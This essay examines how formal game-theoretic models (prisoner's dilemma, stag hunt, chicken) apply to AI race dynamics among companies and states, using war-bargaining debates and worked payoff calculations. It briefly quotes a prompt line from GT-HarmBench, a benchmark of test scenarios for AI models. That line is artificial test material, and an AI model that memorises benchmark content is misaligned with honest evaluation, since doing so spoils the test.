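# Strengths and limits of formal game-theoretic models in AI strategy

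## What a game-theoretic model is and how it reached AI strategy

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, such as how much to bid in an auction or whether to build a missile. The theory took shape in the 1940s, and economists, biologists and political scientists have used it since. Over the past decade or so, researchers have also applied it to AI strategy, meaning the choices that companies and governments make about how fast to build more powerful AI systems and whether to make agreements with rivals. The central worry in that work is that each developer may think the technology dangerous and still hurry to build it, because a rival might finish first.

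### The parts of a game

To describe a situation as a game, an analyst specifies the players, the actions available to each, their payoffs, the order of moves, and what each player knows when choosing. The players are the parties who decide, such as two companies, or the United States and China. For every combination of actions, each player has a payoff, a number that ranks or weighs the outcome for that player. Payoffs cover everything the player cares about, so players need not be selfish. If a company would hate to cause a disaster, its payoffs include that dislike alongside profit and prestige. Two firms that decide in secret count as moving simultaneously, even if one decides a week earlier, because neither sees the other's choice in time to react.

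The analyst uses these assumptions to find a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy is a full plan for every situation that may arise. If each player moves once, without seeing the others' moves, a strategy is just an action. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, because it is stable only against changes by one player at a time.

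To build a formal model, someone writes down all the assumptions and derives conclusions from them mathematically. E-IR's *A Short Note on the Use of Game Theory* warns students of international relations that the theory cannot produce insight about states by itself. Someone has to decide which states count as players and what they want, and that decision comes from outside the mathematics.

The smallest useful game has two players with two actions each. Suppose only two firms, A and B, can build the most advanced AI. Each can race (build it as fast as possible) or pause (hold off). Each firm chooses once, without first seeing the other's choice, so the game has four possible outcomes.

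| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | R, R | S, T |
| A races | T, S | P, P |

The first letter in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. R is the reward for pausing together, and P is the punishment for racing together. If one firm races while the other pauses, the racing firm gets T, the temptation, and the pausing firm gets S, the sucker's payoff. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this standard notation, with "cooperate" for pause and "defect" for race.

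### One table, three games

Which game the two firms are in depends on how they rank the four payoffs.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is above R, R above P, and P above S. The name comes from a story about two accomplices in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each of them terms that make confessing the better choice whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. With 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst, the table becomes:

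| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other player does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives them 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. A promise to pause does not help, since a firm that believes its rival's promise still gains by racing.

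In a stag hunt, R is above T, and P is above S. Here the story has two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. It takes one change to the table, swapping the 3s and the 4s:

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A has no dominant strategy. It does best by pausing if B pauses and by racing if B races. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, the game has two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race. Both firms prefer the first, but the payoffs don't guarantee that they will reach it.

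Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability q. A's expected payoff is then 4q + 1(1 − q) from pausing and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing, so pausing is better whenever q is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives racing an advantage of exactly 1 at every value of q, so A does better by racing however much it trusts B.

This calculation uses the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In *The Game Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Duncan Snidal (1985) distinguishes ordinal payoffs, which only rank outcomes, from payoffs with meaningful units, which also measure the distance between outcomes. If pausing alone would ruin a firm, for example, the 1 in the stag hunt could become −5. The order would not change and the game would still be a stag hunt, but pausing would make sense for A only if it were more than 87.5 per cent sure that B would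 pause too.

Chicken is the third standard game. T is again above R, but S is now above P, so joint racing is the worst outcome for both firms. The usual example is two drivers heading straight for each other. *Social Dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of a busy parent who would rather others brought the refreshments for a school party, but would bring everything rather than have no party. Chicken has no dominant strategy either. In each of its two equilibria without randomization, one firm races and the other gives way. Each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it races, so each has a motive to look as if it will never yield.

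*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches all three games to problems in AI safety: races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. It stipulates these pairings. For example, the prompt for its autonomous weapons scenario states that accelerating while the rival holds back is "my best outcome", which sets the temptation payoff (T) above the reward for mutual cooperation (R) before anyone has made a choice.

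### What the players know about each other

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists usually assume that the players' rationality and payoffs are common knowledge. Some games depend on this assumption more than others. The prisoner's dilemma depends on it very little, as *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, because a firm needs to know only its own payoffs to see that racing is better.

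The same entry describes a mixed case that matters more for AI. A keeps its payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, but B has those of the stag hunt, so B prefers to pause if A does. If B knows A's payoffs and knows that A is rational, however, B can infer that A will race, and so B races too. Each gets 2, whereas if both had paused, A would have got 3 and B 4. A race can therefore occur even when racing is a dominant strategy for only one firm.

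In a true stag hunt, A and B may both want to pause but race anyway, because each doubts the other's intentions or doubts that the other trusts it. A public declaration can help in a way that private opinions cannot, by creating common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He was right to keep the claim modest, because the signatories were employees and could not commit their companies. Even if it were common knowledge that both firms prefer to pause together, joint racing would remain an equilibrium.

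### From RAND to the AI companies

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. After the war, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military and became famous for its work on nuclear strategy, recruited mathematicians to study conflict scientifically. Two of them, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma because they doubted that an equilibrium was the natural solution of a game. Albert Tucker, also a mathematician, later added the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. Early in 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the pair sometimes cooperated, although in equilibrium they would have defected in every round. Nash read a draft of the report and replied that the result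 proved nothing about a single round, and that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether people behave as the equilibrium implies.

An early formal model of an AI race came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by skimping on safety. The paper calculates the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

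Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers at OpenAI, then used the two-by-two table more loosely. Their paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), asked when competing companies would all invest enough in safety. It called this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting serves its interest, given what it expects the others to do. An older definition replaces that last condition with "regardless of what others do". The newer wording covers a stag hunt with too little trust as well as a prisoner's dilemma. Using the same comparison of average payoffs as the one with q above, the paper derived five conditions that favour cooperation: greater trust, a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P.

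Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the table leaves out degrees of cooperation, unintentional defection, and the possibility that rivals can't tell whether a company has kept its word. A later literature survey by two economists lists the paper among studies of AI competition that develop no formal model. That seems a little harsh, since the five conditions follow from an inequality. But it is fair in that the table doesn't represent speed, capability or the risk of an accident, and so could be applied equally well to fisheries.

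The two economists are Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University. Their own work is part of a wave of formal models that appeared in 2026. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms deciding when to stop developing a technology that might destroy both their businesses. If the risk is low relative to the profits, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops, and the problem becomes one of "coordination, not competition". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms slow down and speed up again. It identifies conditions under which racing is the only equilibrium, others under which mutual restraint is the only equilibrium, and a range between them where both are possible.

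Other models from the same year address different parts of the problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies the harm from rivalry. In its illustrative calculation, three racing companies get through a "takeoff", a phase of very rapid AI progress, in 18 months, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months. These figures are only as reliable as the inputs. The model's assumptions about profit and danger determine whether the firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma or something like a stag hunt. It differs mainly in this respect from the bare two-by-two table, which starts with a chosen game.

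### Borrowing the name

Most people who speak of a prisoner's dilemma in AI do not have a formal model in mind. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down, and an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *The problem with slowing down AI*, named domestic and global competition among the obstacles. That same month Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament and former minister, wrote in The New Indian Express that the AI race "is a textbook prisoner's dilemma" because every laboratory and government would be safer if all slowed down, but none can risk being second.

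In the table's notation, the first reason means that R is above P, and the second that P is above S. Both are also true of a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma also requires T to be above R: if its rival stops, a developer must prefer racing ahead to stopping too. Tewari does not say that developers have this preference, and some of the people concerned have said the opposite. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." An executive risks little by making such a remark, and it does not establish that the stag hunt is the right game, but it does show that calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma requires an argument.

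Snidal distinguishes models from metaphors and analogies. A metaphor is loose about what each of its elements corresponds to in the world, even if it uses equations. His example is a mathematically sophisticated treatment of arms rivalry as the motion of springs, which he considers an unfruitful metaphor. A model specifies what its terms correspond to, and its assumptions and conclusions must be logically consistent, which sometimes leads to results that nobody expected. By this test, Tewari's sentence is an analogy. It may still be a good one, since it quickly conveys that sensible people can produce an outcome none of them wants.

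Whether this looseness does any harm depends on the decision being made. An opinion article in The Financial Express, also from September 2026, describes the same predicament without naming a game: every company may prefer a more cautious industry, but none wants to be cautious alone. It recommends rules that bind every developer equally. Such rules, if enforced, would help in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so a reader who accepts the recommendation hardly needs to know which game applies. A government considering a weaker measure, such as inspections that show each side what the other is doing but carry no penalty, does need to know, because reassurance can be enough in a stag hunt but achieves nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. To use a formal model, that government would have to state how it believes the players rank the outcomes. The model could not supply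 evidence for that ranking, and a precise analysis based on a wrong ranking might leave the government worse advised than a loose analogy would.

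## What a formal model can prove, and the case against relying on one

A formal model proves that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. The prisoner's dilemma proves that two rational firms will both race if they rank the outcomes in a certain way, but it doesn't show whether any real firms rank them that way. Still, anyone who disputes the conclusion has to say which assumption is wrong.

In the 1990s, political scientists who study war argued about how useful formal models are. Most of their arguments apply to AI strategy with little change.

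### A gap in the reasoning about war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the best example of the value of formal work on war, though it contains very little mathematics. It showed that even if each side expects to gain more than the fighting will cost, this does not explain why rational leaders go to war unless one adds a further cause. Many scholars had thought that expectation was enough.

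Suppose that A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, B wins it otherwise, and each side suffers losses worth 0.1. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A does better than war under any split that gives it more than 0.5, and B does better under any split that gives A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any split between those two points to war, even though each expects a positive return from fighting. More generally, if A wins with probability w and the two sides' losses from fighting are a and b, both do better than war under any split that gives A between w − a and w + b.

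Suppose instead that A holds only 0.4 of the territory today. A would gain from war, and the usual verbal argument ends there. But B would rather hand over another 0.15 than fight, because it would keep 0.45 instead of the 0.3 it expects from war. The puzzle is why the two sides don't agree to a deal like this.

An imbalance of power affects who gets what but is not in itself a reason to fight, because the width of the range is a + b whatever the value of w. If A's chance of winning were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the range would move up to between 0.8 and 1 but stay just as wide.

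Fearon lists three assumptions behind the result. The states know that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither state prefers a gamble over the stakes to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average value. And they can divide the stakes at any point. Because these assumptions are explicit, a reader can look for causes of war by examining each one, along with what the simple model leaves out.

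One candidate explanation is private information. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.5, A will want at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.6, so no deal is acceptable to both. Earlier writers had often stopped at such disagreements. Fearon asked why the two governments don't share what they know, and answered that each has a reason to lie. A weak state that passes for a strong one gets a better bargain, so B cannot take A's word for its strength even when A is telling the truth. Fearon also argued that two fully rational leaders with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so if they differ only because wars are hard to foresee, the cause is bounded rationality.

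The second cause is an inability to make commitments. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year, and A can then reopen any agreement. By then A will accept no less than 0.8, which leaves B with at most 0.2, whereas B can expect 0.3 from fighting now. A would gladly promise to leave B 0.4 permanently, but nothing could force A to keep the promise. In Fearon's analysis, the shift in power leads to a preventive war of this kind only because the rising state cannot commit to an agreement. Scholars had long explained such wars by the shift itself.

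Fearon was less convinced by a third cause of war, stakes that cannot be divided. France and Prussia, for example, went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. But rivals for an indivisible prize can take turns, pay each other off or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. Powell (2006) later argued that indivisibility should count as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause. Two states could draw lots for a throne, but the loser might then go to war anyway. Because Fearon had set out his assumptions, Powell could correct this part of the argument and keep the rest.

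Informal arguments about an AI race often have the same gap that Fearon found in explanations of war. If some agreement would leave all the companies better off, the fact that each expects to gain from racing does not explain why they race. The explanation must also include what prevents the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, the obstacle is that the companies cannot bind themselves to a promise to pause. If the obstacle is instead that they are hiding how far they have progressed, it calls for a different remedy.

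Fearon's explanation of war cannot be used to predict when one will start. Secrets and unenforceable promises are always present in world politics, and most of the time there is peace. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a single war is much like explaining why a coin landed heads.

### Precise, familiar and untested

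Stephen Walt, then at the University of Chicago, also criticized Fearon's article. His *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999) judged eleven examples of formal work on international security by three standards: consistency and precision, originality, and agreement with evidence. Walt agreed that formal methods help with consistency and precision. He credited Robert Powell with proving that the more resolute state does not always prevail in a nuclear crisis, contrary to what strategists had widely believed. But he objected that this kind of precision had serious drawbacks and brought few other benefits.

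Walt called one fault "methodological overkill". James Morrow had built an elaborate model of crisis bargaining in which states were unsure of each other's strength and determination. Two of its results were that wars do not occur without some uncertainty and that states do not begin a crisis when they believe the other side has a big advantage. Walt did not dispute these claims but found them uninteresting. He described the other fault as old wine in new bottles, and gave Fearon's work as an example. Robert Art and Robert Jervis had written in 1976 that states can make treaties but that no sovereign power ensures compliance. Walt considered "commitment problem" a new label for that observation.

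Walt was right about the history of the idea, and Fearon had already conceded the point. Fearon presented neither cause as wholly new, and wrote that students of war needed to take apart the existing arguments and reassemble them. His contribution was to show that several other popular explanations, including anarchy and mutual hope of gain, fail unless they reduce to one of his two causes. Walt himself thought this useful. A standard of originality that excluded it would also exclude much good work of every kind.

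The charge about evidence is more serious. Walt's figures add up to 89 formal articles in four leading journals between 1989 and 1998, of which 35 contained systematic evidence for the model. The rest relied on deduction and illustrative anecdotes. A policymaker cannot tell from such an article whether its conclusion is true of any actual state.

*International Security*, which had published Walt's attack, printed several replies that autumn, and a later volume, *Rational Choice and Security Studies*, collected the exchange. Most of the respondents had a personal interest in it, because Walt had used their work among his examples. In *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, Powell drew the opposite conclusion from the same count. He argued that if about 40 per cent of formal articles included systematic tests, then testing was a central part of the enterprise. He added that two of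 the most influential informal works in the field, by Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, contained no systematic tests either, yet nobody inferred that Waltz and Jervis were indifferent to evidence. The count cannot settle the dispute, because Walt offered no matching figure for informal research. It does show that a typical formal article of the period was a conjecture, and readers should treat a typical formal article on AI the same way.

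Powell argued for formal models by comparing them to accounting standards. A company can cheat under good accounting rules, but the rules make its finances easier for both insiders and outsiders to inspect. He took an example from Walt's article. Powell had shown in a simple model that whether states cooperate depends on the cost of fighting. Walt replied that this cost was "essentially identical" to the offence-defence balance, an older concept meaning the advantage of attacking over being attacked.

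Powell wrote out the cost of fighting and the advantage of attacking algebraically. Suppose a state wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.5 if the other side does. When war costs 0.1, attacking is worth 0.5 and being attacked is worth 0.4. When war costs 0.3, those values fall to 0.3 and 0.2. The cost of fighting has tripled, but the advantage of attacking is still 0.1. On this definition the two concepts are distinct, and a change in one need not have the same effects as a change in the other. Walt, an experienced scholar, had treated them as one, and it took a few lines of algebra to notice. Powell allowed that Walt might have had another definition in mind, but readers could not tell what it was without a clear specification.

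Powell also gave an example of a formal argument that led to a new and testable claim. A government can show its resolve before any crisis, for instance by signing an alliance, or only after one has begun, by escalating. Fearon derived from this distinction that governments that signal in advance should be more likely to prevent challenges, but less likely to stop a challenge once someone has made it. The second, less intuitive prediction follows because those who challenge a country with a firm ally are mostly rivals who had already taken the ally into account and decided to go ahead. According to Powell, the data fit this pattern better than they fit older explanations based on the balance of power or interests.

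Other respondents focused on consistency. Walt had pointed out that inconsistent theories can be fruitful, and that Darwin developed his theory without axioms. Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, criticized him for tolerating contradiction and held that formal models give "the strongest possible protection against improper argumentation". Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow made a more modest claim, which is easier to defend. They held that consistency is the first test of a theory, and that passing it is necessary but not sufficient. Walt's examples don't really conflict with this. A contradictory theory may be a good starting point, but nobody can safely derive advice from it, because contradictory premises allow contradictory advice.

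Walt also feared that academic departments would come to value technique over knowledge of history and politics. He worried that weak ideas would survive behind what the economist Thomas Mayer had called a "bodyguard of equations", since people who cannot follow an argument cannot criticise it. In *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, Martin (1999), who described herself as a consumer of formal theory and not a producer, surveyed six security studies journals from 1994 to 1998 and concluded that formal work was not about to take over the field. Her finding does not address Walt's worry about obscurity, and few officials who deal with AI can read a proof. Powell accepted that a writer can in principle put any formal argument into ordinary language, though the result may be long and clumsy. Modellers who want to influence policy have little excuse for not stating at least their assumptions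 that way.

### Models fitted after the fact

Five years before Walt, the political scientists Green and Shapiro made a broader attack in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). Rational choice theory treats political actors as pursuing their goals consistently and efficiently, and game theory is its main mathematical tool. In a review, Johnson (1996) quotes their complaint of a "curious disjunction" between the elaborate theory and its few successful applications. The failings they listed included poorly formulated tests and theories developed after the event to fit what had happened. They added that some of the tests researchers did carry out failed by the theory's own criteria.

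An analyst can find a two-by-two game to fit any outcome after the fact. If two firms race, the analyst can say they were in a prisoner's dilemma. If both pause, the analyst can call the game a stag hunt, and if one races while the other gives way, chicken. Each account is logically consistent, but none explains the outcome, because the analyst inferred the payoffs from the behaviour that the payoffs were supposed to explain.

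Walt found something similar in *War and Reason* (1992), a prominent book by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman. Their theory was that democracies keep the peace with one another but may strike first against dictatorships. One of their cases was the dispute over Cyprus between Greece and Turkey, which was then a democracy. Turkey used force in 1974 but not in 1967, although Greece had a military government both times. To explain this, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman argued that the Greek junta operated under domestic constraints "more typical of a democracy". In another case, the confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda in 1898, their model required that France prefer backing down to fighting. Their only evidence of French preferences was the foreign minister's remark that war was preferable to dishonour. As Walt said, he was probably bluffing, but then they needed other evidence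 of what France wanted.

Defenders of rational choice complained that Green and Shapiro had compared it with an ideal science rather than with a rival theory. The complaint has some force, because after-the-fact explanation is at least as common in informal work. One reason Powell gave for formalising was his frustration that scholars could make almost any outcome look consistent with the existing theories. A modeller who adjusts the payoffs has to do it in writing, where a critic can see the change. Modellers can avoid fitting payoffs to the outcome by establishing what the players want from other evidence before looking at the choice under study, but the mathematics doesn't require them to do so.

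### Maps, fables and credible worlds

Both criticisms depend on the assumption that a model should be tested against evidence, as a hypothesis is. Several writers have rejected this, for quite different reasons.

In *Modernizing Political Science*, Clarke and Primo want scholars to judge a model by its usefulness for a particular purpose, not solely by the accuracy of its predictions. In *The Modeling Enterprise in International Relations*, they explain this with a comparison to maps, borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Giere. Maps are partial and of limited accuracy. An underground railway map gets the distances between stations wrong but is still the right one to use on a train. It would be silly to call the map false because of those distances, but reasonable to say that it is no use for walking.

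*A Model Discipline* argues that testing a model's deductions reveals nothing about the model. If the assumptions are true, valid logic already guarantees the conclusions. If the assumptions are false, as they nearly always are when a modeller treats a state as a single rational actor, a correct prediction does not make them true. Lauderdale (2012), reviewing the book under the same title, found its larger points compelling but disagreed about what to demand of theoretical models. His reservation seems right. We learn something about a model when its prediction fails, just as a traveller who follows a map to the wrong station learns something about the map. The evidence a model needs also depends on its purpose. Fearon's model can show that a familiar explanation is incomplete without predicting a single war. But if a model is meant to tell a government how a rival laboratory will respond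 to a pause, its usefulness depends on its accuracy, so its predictions need to be tested against evidence.

In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2006) asks whether theorists have any right to offer advice. The closing passage, reproduced in the blog post *Economic models as fables*, compares models to fables, which draw on life, have a limited scope and are not meant to be tested. He thinks a good model can still have enormous influence, "not by providing advice or by predicting the future, but rather by influencing culture". Rubinstein (2026) maintains this view, writing that he never thought of a model as a description of the real world or as something to test or calibrate.

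This objection is more damaging than Walt's, both because better testing would not answer it and because it comes from someone who has spent his career building such models. It also describes rather well how the prisoner's dilemma has entered the debate about AI, as a story whose moral many people already know. This cultural influence is indirect, but it can still do harm. If a generation of officials has absorbed the story in which the other side always defects, they may not ask whether their own rival has the preferences the story assumes, and the fable gives them no way to check.

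Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, argues that we can learn about the real world from models even if they are stories. In *Credible worlds* (2001), he agrees that theoretical models describe imaginary worlds the modeller has constructed, rather than giving simplified pictures of reality. Only inductive inference can carry a conclusion from such a world to the real one, and the inference deserves more confidence the more credible the model is as an account of what could have been true. Sugden requires the model's assumptions to agree with each other and also to "cohere with what is known about causal processes in the real world", in a passage that the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling* quotes.

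By this standard Fearon's model does fairly well. Governments do bluff about their strength and break treaties that have become inconvenient, although they never bargain over a number between 0 and 1 as they do in the model. Credibility is still a matter of judgement, and a vivid scenario can seem credible to people who have no evidence for it. Hardly anything is known about the causal processes that a model's assumptions would have to match in an AI system that nobody has built yet, so the inference from the model to the real world is correspondingly weak.

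However, we may not be able to avoid using a model. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, disputes the idea that the goal of modelling is always prediction and gives sixteen other reasons to build a model. He also disputes that theories simply summarise data, since a theory often comes first and guides which data people collect. A blog post on his lecture, also called *Why Model?* (2008), highlights his point that making implicit models explicit lets others examine their logic and try to replicate the results. A minister who says "if we pause, they will race" already has a model, with assumptions about the rival's payoffs and what the rival can observe. Writing the model down does not make it truer, but it lets a colleague who disagrees say whether the dispute is about what the rival wants or what the rival knows.

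### What care cannot cure

Trivial results, unreadable prose, missing tests and payoffs chosen to fit the outcome are faults that a careful modeller can avoid. But some of Walt's other objections concern the method itself.

One objection to relying on a formal model is that many games, like the stag hunt, have more than one equilibrium. In 1992 Harrison Wagner published a model in which a strong state punishes a first challenge to discourage a second. Barry O'Neill then pointed out that the model had another equilibrium, in which no defender punishes the first challenge and the second always comes. Logic alone could not determine which would occur. The problem is worse in games that players repeat many times. A set of results known as the folk theorem shows that a great many outcomes are possible in equilibrium in these games if the players care enough about the future. Theorists have responded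 with stricter definitions of rational play, which rule out some equilibria, but then the answer may depend on which definition they adopt. In defence of the models, some situations really do have more than one possible outcome, and an analyst who finds two equilibria has learned that a confident verbal forecast was unjustified. That is useful to know, but a government still can't use it to predict what its rival will do.

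Modellers also have great freedom in choosing their assumptions. Morrow's model implied that war cannot happen without uncertainty. Marc Kilgour and Frank Zagare built another model of conflict between states and found that misperception was neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence to fail. Walt concluded that one can build a model to reach any conclusion one wants. He was nearly right, because a model's conclusion always comes from its assumptions, and a determined author can usually find assumptions that yield it. But when two formal models disagree, a reader can trace the disagreement to particular lines in each. Powell contrasted this with a disagreement among realists, a school of thought in international politics. John Mearsheimer had claimed to derive from five basic assumptions that states try to maximise their relative power, but admitted in a footnote that other realists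 think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance. If both groups were reasoning from the same assumptions, one of them had made a mistake or added something, and nobody could tell which.

The last difficulty is choosing the players, which happens before the model is built. Walt observed that much formal work on security dealt with two-party crises, in part because the mathematics of two players is manageable. Analysts of AI strategy face the same temptation. A race between two laboratories, or between Washington and Beijing, is easy to solve as a game. Chip manufacturers, investors, and employees who might resign or leak are harder to include, and an analyst who begins with two players excludes them from the start.

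## Payoffs: how the assumed stakes decide which game is being played

The tables for firms A and B began with a ranking of the four outcomes. An analyst can also work out the ranking from what the firms stand to win and lose.

If the same two firms both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one firm builds the first system and keeps it under control, that firm gets W (for winning) and its rival gets L (for losing), which is lower than W. If the first system escapes control, it ruins both firms, and each gets D, a large negative number. The chance of this, the catastrophe probability p, is the same whichever firm builds the system. A firm that races alone always builds the first system, and if both race, each has an even chance of building it.

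| A's payoff | Formula | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (A races, B pauses) | (1 − p)W + pD | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| R (both pause) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P (both race) | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| S (A pauses, B races) | (1 − p)L + pD | −1.40 | −2.6 |

The last two columns use W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good. These stakes are invented, and the figures are calculated from them, not estimated in any study. When p is 5 per cent, T > R > P > S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 20 per cent, R > T and the game is a stag hunt, even though the firms want the same things in both cases.

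If B races, A should race too at any p below 1, because P exceeds S by (1 − p)(W − L)/2. B will build its system anyway, and that system is as dangerous as A's would be, so A adds no risk by racing and gains an even chance of winning.

If B pauses, A compares T with 0. Racing alone is worth less than 0 once p exceeds W/(W + |D|), where |D| is the absolute value of D. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, pausing is the best reply to pausing, so a joint pause is an equilibrium. Anyone who thinks a pause makes sense only if disaster is more likely than not is implicitly assuming that disaster is no worse than winning is good.

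### How much trust a pause needs

Even when a joint pause is an equilibrium, the firms may not reach it, because joint racing is an equilibrium too. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing gives A an average payoff of (1 − q)S, and racing gives it qT + (1 − q)P. With the stakes in the table, pausing is better if q is above (1 − p)/(9p).

When p is 12 per cent, just past the threshold, A should pause only if it is at least 81 per cent sure that B will pause too. The required confidence falls to 44 per cent when p is 20 per cent, and to 11 per cent when p is 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out how soon A would notice that B had cheated, and it assumes that A never picks the worse option by mistake. A modest rise in the perceived danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without making a pause likely. When p is between 10 and 12 per cent, for example,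 A should still race even if it is 80 per cent sure that B will pause.

### Racing is not evidence that racing pays

The leading AI companies say they are racing and behave accordingly, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this behavior does not show that racing is in their interest. She compares them to a group of champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions are playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake because they are not in a chess tournament.

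The fact that companies race doesn't show that they would race whatever their rivals did. Joint racing is an equilibrium of the stag hunt as well as of the prisoner's dilemma, so two firms that would gladly pause but don't trust each other look the same as two firms that would race regardless. This holds even if, as an economist might reply, behaviour reveals preferences and companies know their own business better than their critics do. Grace's distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss negotiation as pointless. Both arguments hold only if the incentives favour racing whatever the rival does.

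Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives each of two players 10 units of wealth and lets each build or not build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. This is an ordinary arms race, in which each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In her "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed, so nobody has a reason to build. In a third version, building destroys everything with a probability of one half. On average, a lone builder then loses 1 unit, two builders lose 6 each, and a player who holds off while the other builds loses 10, so each player does best by copying the other.

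With Grace's numbers, the game changes from an arms race to a stag hunt when the chance of destruction passes 45 per cent, and above 90 per cent building is a mistake even if the rival builds. Her threshold is much higher than 10 per cent because a player loses only ten units from destruction, as many as victory would bring. She says the parameters are made up, but her argument requires only that they determine which game is being played, so nobody can take an arms race for granted.

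She also built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of any safety work also benefits the rival. In one of her examples, an AI that is not aligned with human aims has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. The rival puts all its effort into speed and would make somewhat worse use of victory. The best policy in the model is still to put all effort into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because the rival's victory with half-adequate safety is worth more than one's own victory without it.

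The running example excludes this result by keeping p the same however many firms race. Suppose instead that p is 20 per cent with one racer and higher with two. If the second racer raises it above 29 per cent, A does better to pause even if B races, and pausing becomes A's best choice whatever B does. Grace says her spreadsheet probably isn't very good, but it is still a useful warning, because the claim that racing is always the best reply to racing depends on the second racer adding little or no danger.

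### When nobody can decline to build

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), the stakes also determine which game is being played. The players are two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives g more than the other. If only one country accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of finishing first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

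By accelerating against a cautious rival, a country raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)g, at a cost of c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is what the report calls a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt. With g at 10 and x at 0.3, the game changes at c = 2. Against a rival that is already accelerating, the gain is the same and there is no extra cost, because both countries must pay c anyway, so accelerating is always the best reply, as in the running example.

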